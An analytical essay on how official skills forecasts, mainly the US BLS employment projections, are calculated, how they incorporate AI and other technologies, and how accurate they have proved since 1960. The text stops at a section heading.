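# How well national skills forecasts have anticipated technological displacement

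## What national skills forecasts are and who relies on them

A national skills forecast is an official estimate of how many people will work in each occupation in the future, or of the qualifications those jobs will require. Most forecasts cover a period of five to fifteen years. Governments pay for them because training takes time. Students starting a course need some idea of which jobs will exist when they finish, and colleges need it even earlier. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year figures for more than 800 occupations. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, publishes a forecast for the whole EU. Many countries also have their own. ROA, a research centre at Maastricht University, forecasts the Dutch labour market by occupation and type of education, and in the UK the Warwick Institute for Employment Research has long produced occupational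 projections for government skills bodies.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published new projections every two years from the mid-1960s and has published them every year since 2019, according to the history page of its *Employment Projections* programme. Schedules vary more elsewhere. The International Labour Organization's *Skill needs anticipation* (2017) draws on a survey of ministries, unions and employers in 61 countries, which the ILO conducted with three partner agencies, including Cedefop. Some countries analysed existing statistics several times a year, some repeated a fixed exercise every five years, and many updated most of their assessments only occasionally. Respondents most often reported using the assessments to plan education and training.

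The same survey found that qualifications and occupations usually have to stand in for skills, which are hard to measure directly. So a "skills forecast" is mostly a forecast of occupations. Goldstein (1999), in *The early history of the Occupational Outlook Handbook*, defined an occupation as "a bundle of skills embodied in a worker who is in the labor market". Statisticians, who need something they can count, treat an occupation as a category in a standard classification of jobs, and that category can keep its name for decades while the skills it covers change.

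### Projection and forecast

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says its employment figures are not forecasts but projections, which hold only if their stated assumptions hold. BLS assumes full employment in 2035 and technological progress at about the historical pace in its projections for 2025 to 2035, according to the technical note to its *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026). It warns that if technology moves much faster than that, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". It advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of a change more than the exact number.

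The distinction between projections and forecasts is sound, but it does little for the people who use the figures. Someone who has to act on a figure now, such as a student choosing a course, and cannot check its assumptions for ten years will treat it as a forecast. It therefore seems fair to judge the figure as a forecast as well as a projection.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the supply of workers and the demand for them will balance, so its figures cannot show a shortage or a surplus in any occupation. The agency states this in its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*.

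### One figure and the people who use it

In 1938 a committee that President Roosevelt had appointed to review vocational education reported that, for lack of information about job prospects, nobody could advise young people "with any assurance" about their chances in different occupations, and schools could not plan their courses. BLS was given the job of providing that information, with $40,000 for fiscal year 1940. Then the war intervened. In 1944, as Goldstein recounts, the Veterans Administration asked BLS for outlook reports on many occupations. Critics had complained that veterans of the First World War were trained without regard to whether jobs existed, and the agency wanted to avoid repeating that. It bound the reports into a single volume, which became the model for the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. BLS first published the handbook in 1949, and it now describes the work, pay,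 training and prospects of about 600 occupations online.

Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks are a good example of how a forecast reaches its readers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 1,532,400 of these jobs in 2025 and projects 1,446,800 in 2035. The projected loss of 85,600 jobs, or 5.6 percent, is the fifth largest numerical loss in the BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The Handbook's profile of the occupation, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, rounds the decline to 6 percent and attributes it to software that lets fewer clerks do the same amount of work. It also lists 144,100 openings a year.

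BLS makes only national projections. Each state uses them as an input to its own projections, which it produces on its own timetable. The Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry, for example, updates its ten-year figures every two years. For Illinois, O*NET OnLine's *Illinois Employment Trends* projected that the number of bookkeeping clerks would fall from 67,250 in 2022 to 63,130 in 2032, with 7,140 openings a year. Advisers might well use O*NET OnLine, a federal careers site, with students. The site showed "Bright Outlook" next to the occupation's name and "Decline" next to its national growth rate. Both were correct because, according to O*NET OnLine's *Bright Outlook*, an occupation gets the label if it is growing fast, is new, or has at least 100,000 projected openings, and bookkeeping qualified on openings alone.

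Another careers site, CareerOneStop, overstates what employment projections can show. Its *Who needs employment projections?* tells jobseekers that projections can help them answer how hard it will be to find a job after a training programme. That depends on how many other people are looking for the same job, which BLS does not project for any occupation.

Colleges pass the figures on too. Athens Tech, a college in Georgia, told students on the *Accounting* page of its 2021–22 catalogue that employment of bookkeeping clerks would grow by 5 percent between 2018 and 2028. It cited the Handbook's profile of financial clerks, a related group profiled separately from bookkeeping clerks, so it may have applied the figure to the wrong workers.

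Course providers also hear from their national body, the Association for Career and Technical Education. ACTE's *BLS Releases 2024-34 Employment Projections* (2025) listed software developers (287,900) and construction laborers (106,500) among the occupations with the most projected openings. Those numbers appear to be net new jobs over the decade rather than openings. Bookkeeping clerks, with 170,000 openings a year in that edition of the projections, would have ranked well above construction laborers in a list based on openings.

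The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, the main federal law on job training, ties the training it funds to in-demand occupations. State or local boards decide which occupations are in demand with the help of labour market projections. The criterion is the number of positions an occupation has or will have, so a large occupation can qualify even while it is shrinking.

By this stage several versions of the "same" figure are in circulation:

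| Where a reader meets the figure | Period | Projected change | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook profile, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2025–35 | −6% | 144,100 |
| National figure, O*NET OnLine | 2024–34 | −6% | 170,000 |
| Illinois figure, O*NET OnLine | 2022–32 | −6% | 7,140 |
| College catalogue, Athens Tech | 2018–28 | +5% | none given |

The two national rows come from consecutive editions, and the starting count fell from 1,613,400 jobs in 2024 to 1,532,400 in 2025. That one-year drop of 81,000 is nearly as large as the 94,300-job decline the earlier edition had projected for its whole decade. Revisions to the survey data may account for some of the drop.

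### Openings in a shrinking occupation

An occupation that loses jobs can still take on large numbers of people, because workers keep leaving it. Economists call the openings that arise this way replacement demand. BLS counts two kinds of leaver, as it sets out in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations*: those who leave the labour force, because they retire or for other reasons, and those who move to a different occupation. A bookkeeper who changes employer but stays a bookkeeper does not count. The sum is then simple:

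openings per year = (net change in jobs over the decade + number of leavers) ÷ 10

Employment of bookkeeping clerks is projected to fall by 85,600 over ten years, with 1,441,000 openings over the same period. The number of leavers must therefore be about 1,526,600, or some 152,700 a year. Roughly one clerk in ten leaves the occupation each year, and over the decade the leavers nearly equal the whole workforce of 2025. The net loss of 8,560 jobs a year is small by comparison. The number of openings is even larger for cashiers, for whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 6 percent decline in employment and 521,300 openings a year.

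An adviser who tells a student that employers will keep hiring bookkeepers is probably right, but job openings are a poor indicator of technological change because they respond weakly to it. If bookkeeping lost 30 percent of its jobs by 2035, more than five times the projected loss, and clerks kept leaving at the same rate, there would still be around 87,000 openings a year. A student who looked only at that figure would see a large occupation with plenty of vacancies.

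### Headcount, displacement and changing skills

An occupational projection estimates how many jobs an occupation will have. It does not estimate whether the people now in the occupation will be displaced, meaning that they lose their jobs because technology does the work, or whether the skills the occupation needs will change. People often conflate these three questions when they argue about technology and work.

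If an occupation has 1,000 workers, 60 retire or move on every year, and employers replace only 50 of them, it will have 900 workers after ten years. It will have shrunk by a tenth without anyone losing a job, and 500 newcomers will have found work in it. Another occupation might grow from 1,000 workers to 1,100 even though employers in one city install new software and dismiss 200 people, because employers elsewhere hire 300. An accurate projection would show the growth but not the 200 dismissals.

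Replacement figures do not separate displacement from other turnover either, because the BLS counts leavers regardless of why they left. A clerk who loses her job to software and becomes a receptionist counts as a transfer between occupations, just like a clerk who qualifies as an accountant. Some of what looks like healthy turnover may therefore be displacement.

The skills an occupation requires can change whether employment in it grows or shrinks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects fewer bookkeeping clerks, and in the same profile it expects those who remain to enter less data by hand and spend more time analysing clients' books and advising them. A college that read only the growth rate might cut places on its bookkeeping course. Rewriting the syllabus could be more urgent, though neither step would help a clerk of fifty who has just been laid off.

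### The automation commission of the 1960s

When the first detailed American projections were commissioned, many people blamed automation for rising unemployment. The unemployment rate had been about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War and had then crept upward, with a higher rate at each peak of the business cycle. The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 required the Secretary of Labor to evaluate automation's effects, according to the preface to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966). In August 1964 Congress created a national commission, whose members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Congress asked it, among other things, to identify the main types of worker displacement likely over the next ten years and the industries, occupations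 and places they would affect.

*Technology and the American Economy*, the February 1966 report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, blamed high unemployment on weak demand and passive public policy. It pointed out that the rate had fallen from 5.1 percent to 4.0 percent since the law creating the commission passed, after a tax cut and with no slowdown in technology. The commissioners treated displacement as a separate and real problem. In 1964, during an economic expansion, an average of 3.9 million people were unemployed, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point in the year, and between a third and a half of those had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. The commissioners wrote that shifts in employment between occupations "are only an indication, not a measure, of the displacement of individuals".

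They also saw that the speed of a decline matters. Employment can fall without displacing anyone if it falls no faster than workers quit, retire or die. Coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs in the seven years to 1954, or about 8 percent a year, often in isolated places with little other work. The current projection for bookkeeping clerks implies a decline of a little over half a percent a year.

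The commission asked BLS for a projection of the workforce in 1975. BLS had published its first numerical projections in 1960, but only for broad groups such as clerical or service workers. The new projections appeared in an appendix volume to the commission's report and covered 162 occupations. They were the first detailed ones BLS had published, according to *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999). BLS projected that total employment would rise from 70.4 million in 1964 to 88.7 million by 1975, that professional and technical jobs would grow by 54 percent, and that the number of labourers outside farms and mines would stay about the same. It concluded that demand for less skilled workers would hold steady in number but fall as a share of the total, despite fears that automation would wipe out their work.

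Congress had wanted to know whether machines would cause mass unemployment, but the BLS projection assumed they would not. On the commission's instructions, BLS assumed that government would keep demand growing, and it set the 1975 unemployment rate at 3 percent, so the headline total could not have come out badly. BLS still assumes full employment in the final year of every projection, so its figures can show technology moving jobs from one occupation to another but not raising unemployment.

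## How an official projection is calculated and how new technology enters it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used largely the same method since the late 1970s. The method starts with the size of the population and works down to single occupations in six steps: the labour force, the whole economy, final demand, industry output, industry employment and occupational employment. Staff repeat the steps several times, changing assumptions as needed, until the results are consistent with one another. The early steps rely mostly on statistical models. Analysts' judgement matters more in the last two steps, which is mainly where a new technology can reduce an occupation's projected employment.

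### From the population to industry output

To project the labour force, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) starts with the Census Bureau's population projections for each group by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It multiplies each group's projected population by an expected participation rate, the share of the group that is working or looking for work, which it estimates by extending the group's past trend. The BLS *Employment Projections Methods Overview* describes the labour force as the most important outside input to the agency's model of the whole economy. The labour force currently holds down projected economic growth, because the 2024–34 edition projects that it will grow by 0.3 percent a year, compared with 0.8 percent a year in the decade before.

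The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) licenses its model of the whole economy from S&P Global Market Intelligence. In the final year, the model always reaches full employment, which BLS defines as an economy where nobody is out of work because demand is too weak. BLS also sets the rate of productivity growth used in the model. For the 2024–34 edition, BLS's *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025) gives an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent in 2034 and growth in output per hour of 1.7 percent a year, the same as in 2014–24. BLS explains that the model's totals for payroll jobs and for the components of GDP then limit the later steps.

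Final demand is everything that households, businesses, governments and foreign customers buy for their own use. BLS splits it into detailed products and divides the price of each product among the industries that earned it. In the agency's example, a customer pays $20 for a sweater, of which $10 counts as demand for textiles and $10 as demand for retailing. Otherwise, BLS would attribute the shop assistant's work to the textile industry.

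Final demand leaves out what industries buy from each other, such as the steel in a car. BLS adds this with an input-output model, a set of tables recording which industries supply which:

g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here e is final demand for each product, B is the amount of each product that an industry uses per dollar of its own output, D is each industry's share in making each product, and I is the identity matrix. The result, g, is the output of each industry. The inverse adds up the whole chain of supply, such as the steel for a car, the ore for the steel and the electricity for the mine.

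A new technology can add jobs at this stage, because supplying it takes workers. In its August 2026 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment in utilities would grow by 9.8 percent by 2035, partly because AI needs so much electricity. It also projected 120,400 more jobs, a rise of 25.1 percent, in the industry that includes data processing and web hosting.

### From output to jobs

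BLS then works out how much labour each industry needs to produce its projected output. It estimates total hours from three things: the industry's output, its wages relative to its prices, and a time trend that stands in for technological change. Dividing the hours by average working time gives the number of jobs. Output per worker follows from the result:

jobs in an industry = output ÷ output per worker

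BLS takes the time trend from the industry's own history. If an industry has needed a little less labour per unit of output every year, BLS assumes that the decline will continue at about the same pace. Analysts then compare the implied growth in output per worker with past growth. If they expect technology to move an industry off its trend, they change the employment figure by hand.

### From industries to occupations

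The last step divides each industry's jobs among occupations. BLS surveys employers to find each industry's staffing pattern, the share of its workers in each occupation, and then projects how those shares will change. The number of jobs in an occupation is a sum over all industries:

jobs in an occupation = Σ (jobs in each industry × the occupation's share of them)

Suppose an economy has only two industries. Industry A has 1,000,000 jobs, of which 10 percent are clerks, and industry B has 2,000,000, of which 5 percent are clerks. Over ten years A grows by 10 percent and B by 5 percent.

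| | Clerks in A | Clerks in B | All clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% of 1,000,000 = 100,000 | 5% of 2,000,000 = 100,000 | 200,000 |
| In ten years, same shares | 10% of 1,100,000 = 110,000 | 5% of 2,100,000 = 105,000 | 215,000 |
| In ten years, shares cut by a fifth | 8% of 1,100,000 = 88,000 | 4% of 2,100,000 = 84,000 | 172,000 |

With the same industry growth, clerks either gain 7.5 percent or lose 14 percent, depending only on how analysts expect clerks' share of jobs in each industry to change. A cut of only about 7 percent in those shares would cancel the growth, so a modest error of judgement can turn a projected gain into a projected loss.

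The projection moves the 43,000 clerk jobs lost between the last two rows to other occupations, which leaves total employment unchanged. The occupational shares in an industry must add up to 100 percent, so when clerks in industry A fall from 10 to 8 percent, all other occupations together must rise from 90 to 92 percent.

### Output per worker and staffing patterns

Technology can therefore reduce the number of clerks by raising output per worker across an industry or by lowering clerks' share of the industry's jobs.

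Suppose that over ten years output in industry A grows by 32 percent and output per worker by 20 percent. Employment then grows by 10 percent, as in the example. If better software raises output per worker by 32 percent instead, employment in A does not grow. But full employment still requires 3,200,000 jobs in the whole economy, so the 100,000 jobs that A no longer adds go to industry B. If clerks' share of jobs in each industry is unchanged, there are now 100,000 clerks in A and 110,000 in B. The total of 210,000 is only 5,000 lower than in the original projection, even though A has lost all its job growth. The projected numbers of managers, cleaners and drivers in A would also be proportionally lower, whether or not those workers used the software.

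Productivity is therefore an imprecise way to represent a technology that does the work of one occupation. Still, BLS sometimes accounts for technology in an industry's projection. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) explain in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* that BLS projected employment in legal services to grow only 1.6 percent between 2023 and 2033, compared with 4.0 percent for all employment, partly because it expected more law firms to use AI.

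Changes to staffing patterns are more precise. BLS economists read articles and news stories, interview experts, and look at past data and other people's projections. They then decide which way an occupation's share of an industry will move and by how much. They sort their reasons into five kinds, and a table of factors that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published for the 2024–34 edition has examples of each:

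| Kind of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | What the industry produces | Food service managers gain share in cinemas, which are selling more food and drink |
| Sourcing | Who employs the workers | Human resources specialists gain share in consulting firms as other companies contract the work out |
| Productivity | How much each worker gets done | Claims adjusters lose share as software and AI automate much of their work |
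| Occupational substitution | Which occupation does the task | Programmers lose share in computer systems design as other computer workers do more of the programming |
| Capital for labour | Whether a person or a machine does the task | Database administrators lose share as employers automate their tasks |

Several factors can affect one occupation. For personal financial advisors, the economists expected an ageing population to raise demand and automated "robo-advisors" to offset part of the rise. They combine such effects into a single number for the change in the occupation's share. The table gives the direction of each change and the reason for it, but not its size. For example, it shows that BLS expected AI to reduce the share of claims adjusters, but not how much of their work BLS thought AI would do.

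### Photographic workers and truck drivers

Machovec and colleagues use two older technologies to show when BLS makes an adjustment and when it does not. One is the digital camera, which was starting to replace film in the early 2000s. Employment of photographic process workers, who develop and print pictures, had not yet fallen, so the historical data showed no decline. BLS adjusted its models anyway and projected that employment would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. It fell from 86,300 to 28,800 over that decade, and by 2023 only 9,200 jobs remained.

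BLS correctly projected a decline that was not yet in its data. But at the projected rate, 86,300 jobs would have fallen to about 65,900 by 2014, a drop of about 24 percent. The actual drop was 67 percent, nearly three times as large. This was also an unusually easy case to forecast, because the new cameras were already on sale, they did the same job as the old ones, and it was clear who would lose work.

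BLS made no adjustment for truck drivers. Many people in the 2010s expected self-driving vehicles to replace them, but BLS judged that regulation and public concern about safety would delay any effect. Employment of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. If BLS had projected job losses based on those expectations, it would have steered people away from a growing occupation.

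BLS's rule is to adjust a projection only when research gives a clear expectation of how a technology will affect employment. BLS chose both examples itself, so they illustrate this rule more than they test it. Machovec and colleagues class AI with self-driving vehicles as a new kind of technology, which is harder to assess than an improvement to an existing one.

### The AI case studies of the 2023–33 edition

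The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) finalised its 2023–33 projections in June 2024, about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT. Its staff could not study AI's effect on all 800 or so occupations equally closely, so they used published scores of each occupation's exposure to AI to help choose which ones to research, according to the bureau's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. The economists then judged for themselves how AI would affect jobs.

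In each case study, Machovec and colleagues first describe the tasks that AI could do or speed up, then look for anything that would sustain demand for the workers. They found little that would do so for insurance claims adjusters. Drones could photograph a damaged house and AI could produce a first estimate of the payout, so the same number of claims would need fewer people. BLS projected that employment of adjusters would fall 4.4 percent over the decade. It projected a 3.9 percent fall for credit analysts, because their core work is turning large amounts of financial data into a score.

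In other occupations, the economists expected regulation or work still done by people to limit AI's effect on employment. Civil engineers could use AI to check designs against building codes, but regulations would still require an engineer to review and approve each design, and BLS projected employment growth of 6.5 percent. It expected lawyers to spend time correcting AI's errors and advising clients in person, and projected growth of 5.2 percent, slower than in the two previous editions. For paralegals, who do more of the searching and summarising, it projected 1.2 percent.

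Personal financial advisors were among the most optimistic cases, with projected growth of 17.1 percent. Robo-advisors already competed for their core work, but mainly for younger customers with simple finances. In one survey the economists cite, only 5.9 percent of robo-advisor users were in their sixties or older. The economists reasoned that customers who preferred a human advisor would become more important as the population aged. That argument depends on older people's habits changing little over ten years, including those of people who were in their fifties when BLS made the projection.

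BLS projected even faster growth, 17.9 percent, for software developers. AI can write, test and document code, which lets each developer produce more. It may also make software cheaper, so that customers want more of it, and companies need developers to build AI systems. The net effect on employment depends on how much demand rises. Suppose AI raised each developer's output by 25 percent over the decade. Demand for their work would have to rise by 25 percent to keep employment level, and by about 47 percent to produce the growth that BLS projected. Machovec and colleagues do not estimate how much output per developer or demand will rise. They concede that productivity might grow faster than demand but see "no clear evidence to support this conjecture".

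BLS relies on the past trend when evidence of a technology's effect on jobs is unclear. It was unclear for software developers in 2024, and their trend was steep growth. The case of truck drivers shows why this approach can be sensible. But a new technology produces little evidence about jobs until it has begun to change them, so the rule will tend to delay adjustments in the occupations where the past has stopped being a good guide.

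### What the assumptions rule out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that social and demographic trends will continue, no new major war or pandemic will occur, and existing laws will stay in force. It also assumes full employment and technological change at the usual pace, and these two assumptions largely determine what a projection can show about AI.

BLS assumes full employment, so its projected employment total cannot be used as evidence that AI will not cause unemployment. If AI made a tenth of all jobs unnecessary by 2035 and the people who lost them found no other work, BLS would still have projected roughly 96 percent of the labour force in work, with the lost jobs replaced in other industries and occupations.

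BLS has a good reason to assume full employment. People use the projections to plan careers and courses, and a lasting shift from one occupation to another matters more to them than whether the final year falls in a recession. The assumption also has some historical support, since output per hour grew by more than a third between 2004 and 2024 while total employment rose from 144.1 million to 170.0 million. But this shows only that the economy replaced lost jobs at the old pace of change. It may not be able to do so within ten years at a much faster pace.

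The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that even if it assumed faster productivity growth because of AI, its job figures would not change as long as the gain was the same in every industry. Output per hour rises by about 19 percent in a decade at 1.7 percent a year, and by about 40 percent at twice that rate. Since the full employment assumption fixes the number of jobs, the additional productivity all goes into additional output, and the method assumes that somebody buys it. Every industry produces more with the same number of workers, and because staffing patterns are unchanged, every occupation keeps the same number of jobs.

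Productivity gains would move jobs between industries only if they were uneven. The method could account for uneven gains, but BLS says it has no data on how AI's effects will differ between industries and that guessing would be "highly speculative". It therefore keeps overall productivity growth in line with the past. Most of the job losses it attributes to AI come from its economists' adjustments to the projections for particular occupations.

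This is why BLS warns about much faster technological change. The productivity setting, the time trends and much of the evidence on staffing patterns all come from the past. A sudden acceleration would make them all wrong in the same direction, so the errors would not cancel out. The model would still produce a figure for every occupation, to the nearest hundred jobs, and readers could not tell from the figure that it was wrong.

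BLS gives several reasons for adjusting conservatively despite this. Technology has usually displaced workers more slowly than technologists expected, because employers need time to work out how to use it. An occupation is a mixture of tasks, so a tool that takes over some of them may change the job without reducing the number of people doing it. Machovec and colleagues give the example of smartphones, which have changed many workplaces but probably put few people out of work. New technologies also run into technical setbacks, regulation and high costs. BLS can then correct its projections in the next year's edition as evidence comes in.

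The argument from slow adoption is the strongest, and the example of truck drivers supports it. Annual revision is less reassuring for people who use the figures, because improving the next edition doesn't help a student who has already enrolled in a degree based on the last one.

### The projections for 2025 to 2035

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that total employment would grow from 170.3 million to 176.2 million by 2035, an increase of 3.5 percent. Employment had grown by 10.9 percent over the previous decade. Among the 22 major occupational groups, healthcare support was projected to grow fastest, at 13.3 percent, while computer and mathematical occupations were projected to grow by 7.3 percent. Office and administrative occupations were projected to shrink by 4.0 percent, losing 752,100 jobs, more than any other group. Farming, sales and production were the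 only other groups projected to decline.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) considered large language models, image and video generators, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* reports that most of the resulting changes concerned computing, the arts and media, business, sales and office jobs, and legal services. BLS also published categories of AI exposure alongside the projections, but its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that they are not forecasts of growth or decline.

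Most of the occupations with the steepest projected declines were already shrinking because of older technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* projects the largest loss for word processors and typists, at 34.4 percent, followed by telephone operators at 27.6 percent. Data entry keyers decline by 25.5 percent. BLS attributes the decline in telephone operators to automated phone systems, as TechInformed points out, and the decline in data entry keyers to a mixture of AI, mobile devices and software that reads printed text.

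By comparison, BLS expects mild losses in the jobs where it sees AI itself as the main threat. Machovec and colleagues named medical transcriptionists and customer service representatives among the occupations whose core tasks generative AI could most easily replicate. BLS now projects that they will shrink by 4.4 and 5.3 percent in ten years, hardly different from its projections two editions earlier. The revisions were much larger in some occupations that it had expected to grow:

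| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Projected change, 2025–35 | Jobs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | +10.2% | 1,717,800 |
| Personal financial advisors | +17.1% | +1.4% | 299,400 |
| Database administrators | +8.2% | −0.1% | 75,000 |
| Civil engineers | +6.5% | +6.4% | 380,600 |
| Budget analysts | +3.9% | +1.9% | 50,400 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | −0.3% | 404,900 |
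| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% | −5.5% | 376,100 |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.7% | −4.4% | 42,000 |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | −5.3% | 2,666,000 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cut its projected gain for software developers from 303,700 jobs to 174,700, or 10 percent growth. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* shows that the edition in between projected 16 percent growth, so most of the cut came in a single year. The 10 percent figure is still about three times the average for all occupations. BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* attributes this growth to demand for AI, robotics, security software and connected devices. BLS projects a 7.3 percent decline in jobs for computer programmers, a much smaller occupation that it counts separately because its members mainly write and test code.

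BLS can change its judgement of an occupation from one edition to the next, as it did with database administrators. In the 2023–33 edition, it expected AI to create so much demand for well-organised data that their employment would grow despite automation. One edition later, its economists listed the occupation as losing share because employers were automating its tasks or giving them to other workers. AI had changed in the meantime, but the same facts about the work could support either conclusion.

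Financial advisors had the largest revision in the table. BLS counted 321,000 in 2023 and projected 375,900 by 2033. In 2025 it counted 299,400 and projected 303,500 by 2035. An ageing population had justified the first projection, and the population was still ageing when BLS made the second.

As with bookkeeping clerks, the starting count of several other occupations changed sharply from one edition to the next, which makes small projected changes hard to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the 2024–34 edition and the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025–35 give the following counts:

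| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected for 2034 | Jobs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,814,000 | 2,660,300 | 2,666,000 |
| Graphic designers | 265,900 | 271,500 | 253,100 |
| Technical writers | 56,400 | 56,900 | 46,400 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 376,200 | 376,800 | 404,900 |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 356,100 | 337,900 | 376,100 |

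The number of customer service representatives fell by 148,000 in one year, almost as much as BLS had projected for ten years. This may not mean that AI is displacing workers earlier than projected, because the number of claims adjusters, whom BLS also expected to lose work to AI, rose by 20,000, and the number of paralegals rose by 28,700. Here too, revisions and statistical noise in the surveys may account for some of the change.

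Employment of technical writers fell 18 percent between the two counts, but their projected growth rate barely changed, from 0.9 to 0.8 percent, so comparing the growth rates alone would not reveal the drop.

The agency's advice to rely on the direction and relative size of a change works for data entry keyers, whose projected loss is large enough that considerable error would still leave a decline, but not for paralegals. Their projection changed from 0.2 percent growth to a 0.3 percent decline. The projected decline is 1,100 jobs over ten years, and the occupation's count had just changed by 26 times as much in a single year.

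## How accuracy is scored, and the American record since 1960

A projected loss of 1,100 paralegals, in an occupation of about 405,000, is useful only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) usually comes within a few thousand jobs of the actual number. BLS and a few outside economists have compared many of the bureau's projections since 1960 with what happened. In the rounds that ended between 1975 and 1995, the projections for individual occupations missed by 21 to 24 percent on average, which for paralegals would be an error of about 90,000 jobs.

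### Ways of measuring error

The usual measure is the error in level, which is the gap between projected and actual employment as a percentage of actual employment. Rosenthal illustrates it with an occupation that has 8,000 workers in the first year. BLS projects 11,000 and the actual number is 10,000, so the error is 10 percent. The error in growth is larger, because BLS projected 37.5 percent and the occupation grew by 25 percent. A college that expanded its course in line with the projection would have added three places for every two needed to match the occupation's growth.

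The error in growth is the difference between those two rates, here 12.5 percentage points. It matters more to anyone planning courses, because most of the jobs in the final year already existed in the first and were known without a projection.

A simpler test is whether BLS projected the right direction of change. In another of Rosenthal's examples, BLS expects an occupation of 100,000 workers to grow to 105,000, but it shrinks to 95,000. The error in level is 10.5 percent, almost the same as before, but this time students who relied on the projection would have entered a shrinking occupation. The test is crude, however, because it counts a projection of 5 percent growth as correct whether the occupation grows by 1 percent or doubles.

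The "actual" figures also contain errors, because they come from surveys. If the survey in Rosenthal's first example has a standard error of 10 percent, the occupation may have started with 7,200 to 8,800 workers and ended with 9,000 to 11,000. Its true growth could have been anywhere from 2 to 53 percent.

None of this shows whether a projection was worth making. Nobody else publishes comparable projections for the United States, so *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) compared BLS's projections with simple rules that anyone could have applied at the time. BLS now does this too, using a naive benchmark for occupations that assumes each one keeps its current share of all jobs. In *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, BLS accepts that its more elaborate model should beat such rules most of the time.

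An invented economy with three occupations shows how the scoring works:

| | Share today, which is also the benchmark | Projected share | Actual share | Error of projection | Error of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 30% | 28% | 25% | 3 | 5 |
| Nurses | 20% | 22% | 24% | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 50% | 50% | 51% | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | | | 6 | 10 |

The score is the sum of the errors, so a lower one is better. It counts every misplaced job twice, once in the occupation with too many and once in the occupation with too few. Stekler and Thomas therefore halve it, and call the result a dissimilarity index:

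D = ½ × Σ |projected share − actual share|

In the example, D is 3, so 3 percent of jobs would have to move to a different occupation to make the projection correct. BLS's recent scorecards give the full sum.

The score compares shares of employment, so an error in total employment does not affect it. That is fair to BLS when the final year falls in a recession. But the score also would not change if a new technology destroyed a tenth of the jobs in every occupation.

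### The projections from 1960 to 1995

Rosenthal, who was then in charge of the BLS projections office, brought together the evaluations of four sets of detailed projections:

| Period | Occupations projected | Occupations evaluated | Average error in level | Direction right | Direction wrong | Projected to grow but shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 162 | 76 | 20.8% | 84% | 12 | 11 |
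| 1970–80 | 160 | 64 | 22.4% | 78% | 14 | 12 |
| 1980–90 | 687 | 132 | 21.1% | 81% | 25 | 24 |
| 1984–95 | 500 | 348 | 24.0% | 72% | 96 | 80 |

Accuracy did not improve, even though BLS now had a new employer survey, more years of data and better models. The last evaluation may look worse than the others partly because it covered many more occupations, including small ones, which are harder to project. Between 1984 and 1995 the average error was 29 percent for occupations with fewer than 100,000 workers and 12.2 percent for those with 500,000 or more. BLS always got the direction right for broad groups such as clerical or service workers, but Rosenthal concedes that this was "no major feat", because every group except farming was growing.

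BLS got the direction wrong for 147 occupations in the four rounds, and it had expected 127 of them to grow. In the 1984–95 round, 117 of the 348 occupations shrank, and BLS had projected a decline for only 37 of those, fewer than a third. It did much better with the 231 that grew, projecting growth for all but 16. A forecast of growth for every occupation would have been right 66 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for BLS. The average error therefore understates the problem for anyone worried about displacement.

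Rosenthal suspected a "reluctance to project employment declines". He counted only 39 projected declines in the 1984–95 edition and 125 in the 1996–2006 edition, after BLS had changed its practice. (The evaluation's own totals imply 53 rather than 39. BLS recalculated the old projections to fit newer job categories before scoring them, which may explain the difference.)

The same caution affected how analysts turned their judgements into numbers. In the 1984–95 projections, a "moderate" change in an occupation's share of an industry meant 5 to 9 percent, and a "very significant" one meant 20 percent or more. By the 1994–2005 edition, BLS had raised those figures to 20 percent and 50 percent.

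Rosenthal partly excuses the misses. BLS had projected growth of less than 10 percent for six of the 11 occupations that shrank unexpectedly between 1960 and 1975, so the *Occupational Outlook Handbook* would not have presented those six as good prospects. Seven of the 11 had fewer than 50,000 workers, which made their survey figures unreliable. These are reasonable points about the early rounds, when BLS missed about a dozen occupations each time, but they seem less able to account for 80 misses.

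### The dispute over skilled work

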